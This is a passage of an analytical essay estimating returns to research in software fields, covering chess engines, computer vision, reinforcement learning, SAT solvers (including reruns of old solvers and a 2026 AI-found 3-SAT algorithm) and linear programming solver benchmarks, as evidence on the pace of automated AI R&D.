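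Hippke attributes 30–50% of Stockfish's improvement between 2013 and 2021 to hardware. Over that period, desktop processors costing less than $1,000 became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times the computing raised its rating by about 189 points, which is 30% of the 631-point gap between old and new versions in the developers' tests and 50% of the 379-point gap on an independent rating list. These percentages overstate hardware's share, because the developers play their tests on equal hardware. The whole 631-point gap is therefore a software gain, and adding the 189 points from faster processors makes hardware's share 189 out of 820, or 23%. If the rating list's gap also reflects equal hardware, the share is 189 out of 568, or 33%.

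Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, give computing a much larger role. They collected ratings and computing power for 31 chess programs, from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program to Komodo 13.1 in 2019, a period in which the programs' computing power grew about 10^8-fold. Each tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in strength. When planning its machine, the Deep Blue team had estimated a gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

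The 88% includes some of software's contribution, so the remaining 12% is not all of it. Thompson and colleagues relate strength to computing power alone, and software improved over the same decades. By their figures, the growth in computing power accounts for about 34 of the 38 points that programs gained in an average year. But when the programmer Bob Hyatt ran two versions of his engine Crafty on the same hardware, the 2010 version was 360 points stronger than the 1995 one, as brainwagon's *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* recounts. That is 24 points a year from software alone. Adding the two gives 58 points a year, far more than the average program gained, so some of the progress is probably counted twice.

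Thompson and colleagues defend their causal interpretation by citing engineers' experiments in which more computing improved performance. These experiments show that computing matters, but they don't show that a correlation of 88% means computing caused 88% of the improvement. They also don't show how to divide credit between hardware and software when the software works only on fast machines. The 88% makes more sense as the combined contribution of computing and the software written to exploit it.

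### The missing record of effort

Rerunning old and new engines on the same hardware shows how much software efficiency rose between two dates, but not how much research the improvement took. Christiano offered smaller prizes for a plausible estimate of total investment in chess engines over time. Many early engines were commercial products, and Fishtest's public log of tests begins only in 2013.

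Without a figure for the growth in research input, almost any r is possible. If efficiency and research input both grew steadily and efficiency rose 50-fold, r would be 1.7 if research input had grown tenfold, 1.0 if it had grown 50-fold and 0.85 if it had grown 100-fold. Christiano believes investment in chess software grew much faster than investment in hardware, yet he finds software contributed several times less than hardware at 1995 strength. If he is right about the investment, returns to chess software research were poor compared with returns to hardware investment.

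Rerunning old and new programs on the same hardware also cannot separate the programmers' ideas from the computers they used to test them. Christiano's choice of Stockfish 8 keeps neural network training out of the comparison, but by 2016 Stockfish's developers had spent three years testing patches in games played on volunteers' computers. The comparison counts everything they learned from those games as software progress, including anything a team limited to 1995 machines could not have learned.

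## Estimates from author counts and average speed-ups

Rerunning old chess programs measures progress but not the research behind it. For four other software fields, Erdil and colleagues estimated the amount of research by counting the people who publish papers in each. Their central estimates of r are 1.08 for linear programming, 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning and 3.54 for SAT solvers. All four are above one, unlike their estimate for chess. But they had only one average rate of progress for each field, so the results depend heavily on assumptions about how progress unfolded.

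Computer vision here means programs that recognise what is in a picture. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding it when it does well. A SAT solver looks for a way to make a logical formula true, or proves that there is none. Linear programming finds the best plan within given limits, such as the cheapest way to supply several shops from several warehouses.

### Efficiency and author growth

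The efficiency figures come from earlier studies of each field. In vision, the computation needed to train a program to a fixed accuracy halved every nine months. In reinforcement learning, sample efficiency doubled every 11 months, meaning that programs needed half as much practice to reach a given score. Linear programming solvers became nine times faster on equal hardware over 20 years, doubling in speed every 6.3 years.

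Erdil and colleagues inferred the figure for SAT solvers from Fichte, Hecher and Szeider's 2020 conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much to SAT solving as better hardware. They combined this conclusion with Moore's law, the rule of thumb that hardware doubles in efficiency every two years, and gave SAT software the same doubling time. They note that progress has been faster than this on some SAT problems and much slower on others.

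They measured research input with OpenAlex, an open database of publications that labels papers by subject. They counted the different people who published papers under the labels "reinforcement learning", "Boolean satisfiability problem" and "linear programming". For vision, a paper had to carry both "computer vision" and "deep learning", the label for methods that use large neural networks.

Erdil and colleagues report naive ratios, and the growth in authors follows from them. A doubling every nine months is continuous growth of 92% a year. The naive ratio for vision is 1.45, so the number of authors must have grown by 92/1.45, or about 64% a year. The same division gives the other author growth rates:

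| Field | Period | Efficiency growth per year | Author growth per year | Total efficiency gain | Total author growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 92% | 64% | about 10,000-fold | almost 600-fold |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 76% | 46% | 21-fold | 6-fold |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 35% | 8% | about 1,400-fold | 6-fold |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 11% | 7% | 9-fold | 4-fold |

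These are continuous rates, which suit the Jones law. At a continuous rate of 64%, there are 89% more authors after a year.

### Updating on a single observation

A single speed-up cannot determine the four unknowns of the noisy Jones law, so Erdil and colleagues started with a prior for each and updated it.

For lambda and beta they chose a half-Cauchy prior. This is a curve over the positive numbers that is highest at zero and falls off so slowly that very large values remain possible. Half of its probability lies below 1, 5% lies below 0.08 and 5% lies above 12.7. Since r is lambda divided by beta, the two priors together imply a prior for r, with the density

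(4/π²) × ln(r) / (r² − 1)

The prior on r has a median of exactly 1, because lambda and beta have the same prior, so r is as likely to be above 1 as below it. The 90% range runs from 0.027 to 37.5. Erdil and colleagues kept the prior this wide because narrowing it to fit a field's known rapid progress would count the same evidence twice.

For the update, Erdil and colleagues had to calculate the probability of the observed speed-up under each combination of values. For Stockfish they could use an approximation that works over short intervals. Here the two measurements of efficiency are up to 21 years apart, so they used a version of the noisy Jones law that has an exact solution. This version does not include sudden jumps of the kind Stockfish had in 2020.

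The choice of prior for theta mattered a great deal. Theta sets how fast progress is at the start of the record, so its prior needs a typical starting pace per year. Erdil and colleagues set this pace to r × gI, the pace of steady growth.

A simplified case without noise shows why this matters. Suppose the number of authors grows exponentially and multiplies by N over the whole period, while efficiency multiplies by G. Let s be the starting pace of efficiency growth divided by the steady pace. Then the solution of the Jones law is

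G^beta = 1 + s × (N^lambda − 1)

If s is 1, the field is in steady growth from the start. The equation becomes G^beta = N^lambda, and r equals the naive ratio. If s is above 1, the field had a fast start that it could not sustain, and r is lower than the naive ratio. If s is below 1, r is higher. With lambda set to one, the two fields at the extremes of author growth give these values:

| Starting pace | r in computer vision | r in linear programming |
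|---|---|---|
| A third of the steady pace | 1.75 | 2.97 |
| Equal to the steady pace | 1.45 | 1.51 |
| Three times the steady pace | 1.24 | 0.92 |

The starting pace matters much less in computer vision, where the number of authors grew almost 600-fold, so the early years have little effect on the total. In linear programming the number of authors grew only fourfold, so the same uncertainty about the starting pace can move r from well above one to below it.

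A prior favoring a faster start would have produced lower estimates. Erdil and colleagues found that when progress is much slower than the assumed time scale, the update tends to account for the shortfall partly through diminishing returns, meaning a small r. The update is therefore close to a naive ratio with error bars, at least in the fields with the most growth.

Computer chess is the only one of these fields where we can check the assumption that efficiency grows at its steady rate from the start, and the assumption is wrong there. Under the values fitted for Stockfish, efficiency initially grew at nearly nine times its steady rate. The prior gives such a start a low but nonzero probability. If the only data on Stockfish had been its average progress of 55% a year, the update would probably have put r much closer to the naive ratio of 2.4 than to the fitted 0.825.

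If the four fields had started as Stockfish did, with s at nine and lambda at 0.4, the same equation would give an r of 0.8 in vision, 0.5 in reinforcement learning and 0.4 in linear programming. Only SAT solvers would stay above one, at 1.3. This is an extreme case. It is more plausible for vision and reinforcement learning, whose records begin when deep learning was new to the field, than for linear programming, which was already decades old in 1998.

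### The estimated values

| Field | Median r | Middle half of the probability | 90% credible interval | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 1.24–1.60 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 1.10–2.01 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 | 2.64–4.23 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.68–1.51 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 |

The medians are all below the naive ratios, probably in part because the prior's median of 1 pulls them down. The pull is strongest in linear programming, where the evidence is weakest. Under the model, the probability that r exceeds one is more than 75% in vision and reinforcement learning, but only slightly more than 50% in linear programming.

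The median estimates of r exceed one in all four fields, but the difference from one is statistically significant only for SAT solvers. The 90% interval for SAT solvers starts at 1.28, so the probability that r is above one is more than 95% under the model. Epoch AI writes that the difference is not statistically significant in any of the four fields.

The SAT result also holds if the assumed doubling time is far off. If SAT software had taken four years to double instead of two, the naive ratio would still be 2.1, and it would fall to one only with a doubling time of more than eight years. The larger risk is that the number of authors is a poor measure of the work that went into SAT solvers. In steady growth, r would be one if the true input had grown by 35% a year rather than 8%.

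The separate estimates of lambda and beta are much less certain than those of r:

| Field | Lambda (90% interval) | Beta (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.41 (0.29–6.02) | 0.99 (0.22–4.05) |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.48 (0.27–6.65) | 1.02 (0.21–3.91) |
| SAT solvers | 2.14 (0.39–11.3) | 0.65 (0.14–2.89) |
| Linear programming | 1.26 (0.22–5.77) | 1.29 (0.25–4.95) |

The median estimate of lambda is above one in all four fields. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the pace of progress, and in SAT solving would multiply it by 4.4. That is hard to believe, and the Stockfish data gave a lambda of only 0.39. The intervals are wide enough to include values that low in all four fields, though only barely for SAT solvers.

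### Doubts about the author counts

Erdil and colleagues had only one observation per field, so they could not test, as they had for chess and the US economy, whether research input has any detectable effect. A field whose efficiency doubled at regular intervals, however many people worked in it, could produce the same observation. The prior rules out that case by assuming that lambda is positive.

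Erdil and colleagues used their judgement to choose which authors to count, and they warn that the results are sensitive to that choice. Their vision count includes only researchers labelled with both computer vision and deep learning. Few vision researchers used deep learning in 2012, so this group starts small and grows very fast, partly because existing vision researchers took up deep learning. If the relevant group were instead all vision researchers and had grown by 30% a year, the naive ratio would be 3.1 rather than 1.45.

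The reinforcement learning count includes everyone who publishes on the subject, while the efficiency figure covers only how much practice a program needs. If the number of people working on that problem grew faster than the field as a whole, r would be lower than 1.58.

In the two slow-growing fields, a small error in author growth changes the estimate a lot. In linear programming, the naive ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.0 if the true input grew by 11% a year rather than 7%. Someone who wrote one paper in a year counts the same as someone who worked on solvers full time, so a change in the mix of authors could easily produce an error of that size.

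Some ideas also come from outside the field, and economists call these spillovers. Suppose that half the research behind better linear programming solvers came from people who publish on the subject, a group growing by 7% a year, and half from a neighbouring group growing by 15%. Total input would then have grown by 11%, and the naive ratio would again be about one. If the neighbouring group had grown more slowly than 7%, the ratio would be above 1.5. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that leaving out a neighbouring field biases the estimate unless its workforce grows at the same rate as the one the analyst counts.

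An author count also leaves out researchers' growing use of computing for experiments. Including it would probably make measured research input grow faster and lower the estimate of r.

The estimates also measure different kinds of efficiency. Epoch AI points out that the vision figure concerns training and the reinforcement learning figure concerns sample efficiency, or how much practice a program needs, so neither measures running efficiency. Better sample efficiency may not save computation, since a program can learn from fewer attempts by doing more calculation on each one. It matters a great deal for a robot, where every attempt takes time and money, but it is a poor guide to how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips could run.

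Erdil and colleagues still prefer the Bayesian estimates to the naive ratios, because the ratios depend on the same choice of authors and the same equation but have no uncertainty estimates.

### Re-estimates from paper counts

A year later, Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They kept vision and reinforcement learning, dropped SAT solvers and linear programming, and added language models. They describe their input as the number of papers rather than authors, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more. For language models, they used papers labelled both "natural language processing" and "deep learning".

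Chan and colleagues report the central estimates from this work as lying between 1.2 and 1.9, and Ho and Whitfill write that the highest is the one for language models. Chan and colleagues give the 90% intervals without naming the fields, but only one of them excludes one, which matches what Ho and Whitfill write about language models. If the other two follow the order in which Ho and Whitfill list the fields, the results compare with the earlier ones as follows:

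| Field | 90% interval, Erdil and colleagues | 90% interval, Ho and Whitfill |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.82–2.42 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.46–3.67 | 0.38–2.71 |
| Language models | not estimated | 1.07–3.21 |

The new interval for vision is about an eighth lower at both ends, and the one for reinforcement learning about a fifth lower. This could be because the number of papers grew faster than the number of authors. But Chan and colleagues describe the input as unique authors, and if they are right, the difference must come from something else, such as the years covered. Either way, the change is small compared with the width of the intervals. Both versions use the same database, the same labels for these two fields and the same method, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

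Ho and Whitfill doubt their own input measure, mainly because of spillovers. The Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, uses residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. That idea drew heavily on work in computer vision, which a count of language papers misses. Adding all vision papers would not solve the problem, because many are unrelated to language models.

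They also tried measuring input by the staff and computing of a single company, OpenAI, which leaves out the academic research it draws on. They think including academia would raise r. AI companies have nearly doubled their staff each year and OpenAI more than doubled its computing in a year, while academic research has probably grown more slowly, so the combined input would have doubled fewer times for the same progress. But they also say that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful, because nobody knows whether those ideas work at the scale of the largest models.

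Their output measure has the same limitation as the earlier one. They had only an average rate of software progress and assumed it was constant. They consider the evidence for a constant rate weak, and suggest that progress may have accelerated with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A measurement from the middle of each period would show whether progress in a field had slowed down or sped up.

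Ho and Whitfill also call a lambda above one unrealistic, but they hope that the ratio of lambda to beta is roughly right even if neither value is. The separate values still affect how fast progress would speed up, and Chan and colleagues use them to estimate this. They use the averages over the three fields, 1.40 for lambda and 1.01 for beta, and assume that software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the one before, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months.

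If lambda were instead 0.4, close to the chess value, and r stayed the same, each doubling would take 93% as long as the one before, and the tenfold rise would take about four and a half years. One average speed-up per field is not enough to tell these two cases apart. Both cases also assume that AI researchers can make progress without more chips for experiments, and Ho and Whitfill estimate that correcting for this would put all their values of r below one.

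## SAT solvers: reruns and competition records

The estimate for SAT solvers, a median r of 3.54, is the highest of any software field, but the record of progress behind it is the least direct. Erdil and colleagues inferred the speed-up from the conclusion of an experiment that measured how many problems old and new solvers could solve, rather than the speed-up itself. The experiment's full results suggest a smaller speed-up and a lower r, at least for easier problems. Reruns of competition winners could replace the inference with yearly measurements.

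### What a SAT solver does

SAT is short for the Boolean satisfiability problem. A formula contains variables that can each be true or false, grouped into clauses, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Take these three clauses:

(x or y) and (not x or z) and (not y or not z)

If x is true, the second clause forces z to be true, and the third then forces y to be false. If x is false, the first clause forces y to be true, and the third then forces z to be false. So two of the eight combinations satisfy the formula. With 300 variables there are 2^300 combinations, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so nobody can try them all. Engineers still want answers for much larger formulas, for example to check whether any input makes a circuit give a wrong result.

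The leading solvers for such practical problems use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). The solver guesses the value of one variable and works out which other values the clauses force. If this leads to a contradiction, the solver traces which guesses caused it and adds a clause that rules out that combination. Suppose the example had a fourth clause, (not x or y). Guessing that x is true would now force both y and z to be true, which breaks the third clause. The solver would add the clause (not x) and never try that guess again. In a large formula, one learned clause can rule out an enormous number of combinations. CDCL solvers took over in the late 1990s from programs that simply backtracked after each contradiction.

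### The time leap experiment

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) asked whether better software or better hardware had improved SAT solving more over two decades. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor and on a 2019 computer with a 3 GHz Intel Xeon. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 MB of memory for each of 200 problems. The problems came from competitions in 2009 and 2012, because older sets were too easy for modern solvers and many newer problems were too large for the old computer.

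| Solver | Problems solved, 1999 computer | Problems solved, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| *Average of the old solvers* | *53* | *80* |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |
| *Average of the new solvers* | *94* | *191* |

New solvers on the old computer solved 94 problems on average, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. If a problem counts as solved when any of the three solvers finished it, both combinations solved 124. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

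Better software and better hardware achieved much more together than separately. Compared with the old solvers on the old computer, the old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 27 more problems, the new solvers on the old computer solved 41 more, and the new solvers on the new computer solved 138 more.

The comparison also depends on which solvers are used. Grasp gained almost nothing from 20 years of hardware improvements, while siege solved two and a half times as many problems on the new computer as on the old one. MapleSat19, the best solver on the new computer, did worse on the old computer than siege did on the new one. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation for this, but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it for modern hardware.

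They also ran solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style, without hardware-specific tricks, which helps to separate the effect of the algorithm from the quality of the programming. On the new computer, Knuth's CDCL solver, which learns from conflicts, solved 98 problems. His solver for the older backtracking method solved 4, or 45 when another program simplified the formulas first. Learning from conflicts therefore accounts for a large part of the progress, but the leading solvers of 2019 solved nearly twice as many problems as Knuth's CDCL solver.

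### From solved problems to a speed-up

The time leap experiment compared new SAT solvers on an old computer with old solvers on a new one. A tie would mean that the software gain equaled the difference in speed between the computers. The result was close to a tie, with a slight advantage for the new solvers, so the software gain was at least about as large as the speed difference.

The Moore's law rate that Erdil and colleagues assumed would make this difference about 1,000-fold over 20 years, which seems far too high for these two machines. All the solvers were sequential programs, which use one processor core at a time, and the new computer's clock ran only 6.4 times as fast as the old one's. For a 1,000-fold difference, each clock cycle would have to do about 160 times as much work. Processor cores did come to do more work per cycle, but the improvement was far smaller than that.

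The next table shows how the naive ratio changes with the assumed improvement per cycle. It uses the 20-year gap between the computers and the 8% yearly growth in authors from the earlier estimate.

| Work per clock cycle, new against old | Speed difference | Doubling time of software efficiency | Naive ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 6.4-fold | 7.5 years | 1.1 |
| 4 times | 26-fold | 4.3 years | 2.0 |
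| 10 times | 64-fold | 3.3 years | 2.5 |
| 160 times (Moore's law) | 1,000-fold | 2 years | 4.2 |

The naive ratio would fall to one if the doubling time were about eight years, but the clock speeds alone imply a shorter doubling time. If growth was steady, a ratio of about two is more plausible than one above four.

These figures cover only problems that the old solvers could finish on the new computer. They probably understate the new solvers' advantage on harder problems, since in chess the advantage of newer software grows with difficulty. The new solvers finished 191 problems on the 2019 computer. The old solvers might need a computer thousands of times faster to do the same, but nobody knows the actual figure.

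Whether growth was steady is more doubtful. Fichte and colleagues also ran several solvers from the middle of the period:

| Solver | Problems solved, 1999 computer | Problems solved, 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| siege, later version (2004) | 45 | 93 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 84 | 178 |
| Lingeling (2013) | 87 | 186 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| Lingeling (2019) | 70 | 179 |

Most of the improvement came in the four years between siege and MiniSat. On the new computer, MiniSat already solved 178 of the 200 problems, which left little room for later solvers to improve. The old computer's results don't have this ceiling, but it probably puts recent solvers at a disadvantage. The slowdown after 2008 may therefore be partly an artefact of the tests.

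Faster early progress would lower the estimate of r, as in the other fields. If software improved 26-fold, progress began at three times its steady pace, and lambda was 0.4, r would be just under one. The single average speed-up cannot rule out this case, so the SAT estimate is much less certain than its 90% interval suggests.

### Competition winners on one machine

SAT researchers held their first solver competition in 1992 and have held one almost every year since 2002. The results show which problems each solver finished within the time limit and how long it took. Fichte and colleagues took 900 seconds as the usual limit, but recent competitions have allowed 5,000. The results do not form a continuous series, because the organisers keep changing the problems. In recent years at least 75% of the problems were new, so a winner that solves more problems than last year's winner may have had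 easier ones.

Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) removed this difficulty in *The SAT Museum* by rerunning old solvers. They collected 24 solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, and repaired the code so that modern compilers would accept it. They ran all of them on the same type of processor, from 2016, with a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem. The problems came from six competitions between 2002 and 2022. Biere (2023) extended the collection to the 2023 winner in a longer talk of the same name.

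Biere and colleagues wanted to answer a claim by the SAT researchers Karem Sakallah and Joao Marques-Silva that there had been no major breakthrough in solver performance for nearly two decades. They found that, with minor exceptions, newer solvers solved more problems on all six sets. Performance improved only slightly in most years but jumped every three to five years.

One jump in performance came around 2006, after developers began to simplify formulas before the search. Another came with the 2016 winner on the older problem sets, but with the 2019 winner on the 2021 and 2022 sets. Biere and colleagues attribute this second jump partly to local search, which gives every variable a value and then repairs those values step by step. They also credit it to more aggressive removal of variables and a technique that periodically changes which values the solver tries first. A fit of the Jones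 law would have to allow for such jumps, as the chess fit did for the neural network of 2020.

Developers test their solvers on problems from earlier competitions, so part of the measured gain may be tuning to those problems. The 2022 winner was based on the 2021 winner, and its developers could use the 2021 problems, so it is unsurprising that it beats its predecessor on them. The 2002 problems are a fairer test because recent developers are unlikely to have tuned for them. On those 100 problems, the 2019 winner came first, ahead of the winners of 2020, 2021 and 2022, but the results still show clear progress over the longer period. In 2020 the competition organisers also ranked some solvers only on new problems, and the same solvers came top as in the main ranking.

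Biere and colleagues acknowledge another source of bias, because all of them take part in the competition or help organise it. They publish their solvers, patches and log files, so others can check the results.

The gains also differ by type of problem. Biere and colleagues recount a study by Kochemazov, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva of solvers that handle a long series of related problems. When the goal was to make as many clauses true as possible, the competition winners of 2016 to 2020 did no better than the much older MiniSat, except in two families of problems. At finding the variables that have the same value in every solution, however, the modern solver CaDiCaL beat MiniSat by a large margin. Efficiency growth since about 2008 could therefore be close to zero or very fast, depending on the solver's use. An estimate of r from the competition would apply to the mix of problems that its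 organisers chose.

### Using the reruns to estimate r

The reruns report the number of problems solved rather than efficiency, but the log files also contain running times. Suppose a 2011 solver needs a limit of 5,000 seconds per problem to finish 150 problems, and a 2022 solver finishes as many with a limit of 500 seconds. The efficiency gain at 150 problems is then tenfold. If the 2022 solver finishes 200 problems with the 5,000-second limit, the gain at 200 is unknown, because the 2011 solver doesn't finish that many. An analyst could compare each winner with the next, where the overlap is large, and multiply the gains, but the result would still depend on the number of problems chosen for each comparison.

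Such a series would have about 20 yearly values, far more than the minimum of four. The analyst could measure input by counting the authors in each year or, more narrowly, the solvers that teams enter in the competition. If that input grew smoothly, the analyst could still learn little about lambda and beta separately, but could see whether progress slowed down.

Neither Erdil et al. nor Biere et al. fitted the Jones law to this record. Biere et al. measured performance without estimating how much research produced it, and left explaining the jumps to later work.

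### The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026

In October 2026 AI systems produced the largest theoretical advance on SAT in decades, but it has not made practical solvers faster. It concerns 3-SAT, in which each clause contains three variables. Trying every combination of values for n variables takes about 2^n steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above zero. Under this hypothesis, each extra variable multiplies the worst-case time by at least a fixed factor.

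OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis within days of each other. In Anthropic (2026), *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, the company reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. The algorithm also counts the solutions, which is harder than finding one. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, it is

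2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks very slowly. For a formula with a million variables, n is only about 2^20. With base-2 logarithms and ignoring the constant hidden by the O, the fraction is 0.75 when n is 2^64 and 0.5 when n is 2^256, a number close to the count of atoms in the observable universe.

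Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains why the gain comes so late. Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of K tables in which each pair of tables shares some bits. It rewrites the calculation as a sum of faster ones, merges groups of tables, and repeats the procedure on the merged network. Each level cuts the exponent by a constant factor, about 1/√2 in the best version, but squares the number of tables needed. After j levels, log K has grown by a factor of 2^j and the exponent has fallen by a factor of 2^(j/2), so the exponent falls only in proportion to 1/√(log K).

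Majdoddin estimated how large a problem must be before the proved bound beats the best known algorithms. For general 3-SAT, the threshold is about 2^(8.6 billion) variables, a number with 2.6 billion digits, down from about 2^(2.2 trillion) for the original version. Majdoddin also showed, using only the main term of the running time, that no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can beat the best known algorithms below about 2^6000 variables. Better constants will not be enough to make a usable algorithm, which would need a kind of building block that no known construction supplies.

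OpenAI's algorithm is no more practical. Szeider, one of the three researchers behind the time leap experiment, calculated in a note, *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the version with the stated running time tries every combination unless a formula has at least 2^131071 variables or clauses. On any input that fits in a computer's memory, the algorithm is an exhaustive search.

Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat CDCL in practice. The researchers who proved the time leap result are working on a different question from those who study worst cases. CDCL solvers succeed because clause learning can exploit the structure of practical formulas, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis never limited how fast a solver could be on those formulas.

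The refutation has changed theory less than it first seemed to. Researchers had used the hypothesis to show that many other problems are hard. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that many of these results still hold, with slightly smaller exponents, under a weaker hypothesis from 1990 that the new algorithms do not contradict. Markus Hecher, another of the time leap researchers, is a co-author.

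Solvers could still benefit indirectly, since only weeks have passed and methods from theory sometimes find other uses. Majdoddin found that, if recent bounds on the speed of matrix multiplication hold, the new technique already reduces the number of steps for a network of just four tables from N^4 to about N^3.93. Here N is the number of values that the bits shared by two tables can take. This is a small gain on one theoretical subproblem and a long way from a faster solver.

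The new algorithm adds to research without adding to measured efficiency. The papers that follow it will probably appear under the same database label as papers on practical solvers. Counting their authors would then raise measured research input while solvers stayed the same, which would lower the estimate of r. It would also miss most of the research that AI systems do. Anthropic's paper names the company as its only author, so the 14 million tokens behind the core algorithm would count as one author at most.

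## Linear programming: solver benchmarks over two decades

The evidence for linear programming is more direct than for SAT solving, because researchers have timed old and new solvers on the same computer. One such comparison found a ninefold gain in speed between the solvers of about 2001 and those of 2020, and the field's median r of 1.08 is based on that gain. For mixed-integer programs, a harder class of problem that the same commercial packages solve, the gain over those years was about 50-fold.

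### Linear and mixed-integer programs

Suppose a workshop makes tables and benches. A table earns $50 and takes six hours of work and one sheet of wood. A bench earns $40 and takes four hours and two sheets. The workshop has 24 hours and six sheets a week. If it makes x tables and y benches, its linear program is

maximise 50x + 40y, subject to 6x + 4y ≤ 24, x + 2y ≤ 6, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0

On a graph, the plans within these limits fill a four-sided area, and one of its corners is always a best plan. The corners earn $0, $200, $210 and $120, so the best plan is three tables and one and a half benches a week, which earns $210.

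The simplex method, which George Dantzig invented in 1947, starts at one corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there is none. Interior-point methods, which became popular after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the inside of the area. They need far fewer steps, but each step involves solving a large system of equations. The usual commercial version, the barrier method, stops close to the best plan, and a stage called crossover then finds an optimal corner.

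In a mixed-integer program, some of the variables must be whole numbers. If benches must be whole, rounding the best plan down to three tables and one bench earns $190, but four tables and no benches earn $200. Solvers find such plans by branch and bound. They first solve the problem without the whole-number rule, then split it into one problem with at most one bench and one with at least two, and solve each. The second branch can earn at most $180, so a solver that already has the $200 plan can drop it. In a large problem the number of branches can grow enormously, and much of the progress has come from avoiding them.

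### Twenty years of solvers on one computer

Koch, Berthold and colleagues compared two generations of commercial solvers in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022). The old generation was CPLEX, Xpress and MOSEK in versions from 2000 to 2003. The new one was later versions of the same three, plus Gurobi and COPT. For each problem, they kept only the fastest time in each generation, as if a user always knew which solver to pick.

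The 60 linear programs came mostly from the public benchmarks of the mathematician Hans Mittelmann. The 339 mixed-integer programs came from three editions of MIPLIB, a shared library of test problems. Koch and colleagues left out problems that were too easy to time and mixed-integer problems that the new solvers could not finish in six hours. Both generations of solvers ran on an eight-core desktop computer with an Intel i7-9700K processor.

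| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tested | 60 | 339 |
| Finished by both generations within 24 hours | 56 | 105 |
| Average software gain on those | 9-fold | 50-fold |
| Hardware gain | 20-fold | 20-fold |
| Combined gain | 180-fold | 1,000-fold |

To measure the hardware gain, Koch and colleagues ran the same old program on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the new computer. The barrier method of CPLEX 7 ran 21 times as fast on the new machine, averaged over 33 linear programs. They also timed CPLEX's code for network problems, which had not changed in 20 years. According to the slides for the study, its average time fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, and the 2019 version took as long as the 2000 version on the new machine. With all eight cores busy, it took 121 seconds, which cuts the hardware gain to about ninefold.

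Part of the ninefold software gain depends on multicore hardware, because the new solvers could use all eight cores while the old ones mostly used one. Developers had also tuned the newer solvers on MIPLIB problems, which Koch and colleagues say could overstate progress.

### From a ninefold gain to r

A ninefold gain over 20 years is log2(9), or 3.17, doublings, which is one every 6.31 years. The naive ratio of 1.5 uses this doubling time. With the mixed-integer gain and the same 7% yearly growth in authors, the ratio is 2.7. The author count may fit mixed-integer research less well, but the number of authors would have to have grown 50-fold in 20 years for that ratio to fall to one.

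These ratios assume steady growth, and here there is some evidence about the starting pace. Koch and colleagues recount earlier tests of CPLEX alone, in which its linear programming code became 2.3 times faster between 1997 and 2001 and its mixed-integer code about 12 times faster between 1997 and 2002. That is growth of 21% and 50% a year, roughly double the later average in both cases. Putting these starting paces into the noiseless Jones law gives much lower returns:

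| | Linear programs | Mixed-integer programs |
|---|---|---|
| Software doubling time | 6.3 years | 3.5 years |
| Naive ratio | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| r with the measured starting pace, lambda = 1 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| r with the measured starting pace, lambda = 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

If lambda is one, r is on one side of the threshold for linear programs and on the other for mixed-integer programs. If lambda is closer to the chess value, r is below the threshold for both. The starting paces are rough estimates because they come from one company's solver and different test problems, but they are better evidence than the assumption that growth was steady from the start.

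### Problems the old solvers never finished

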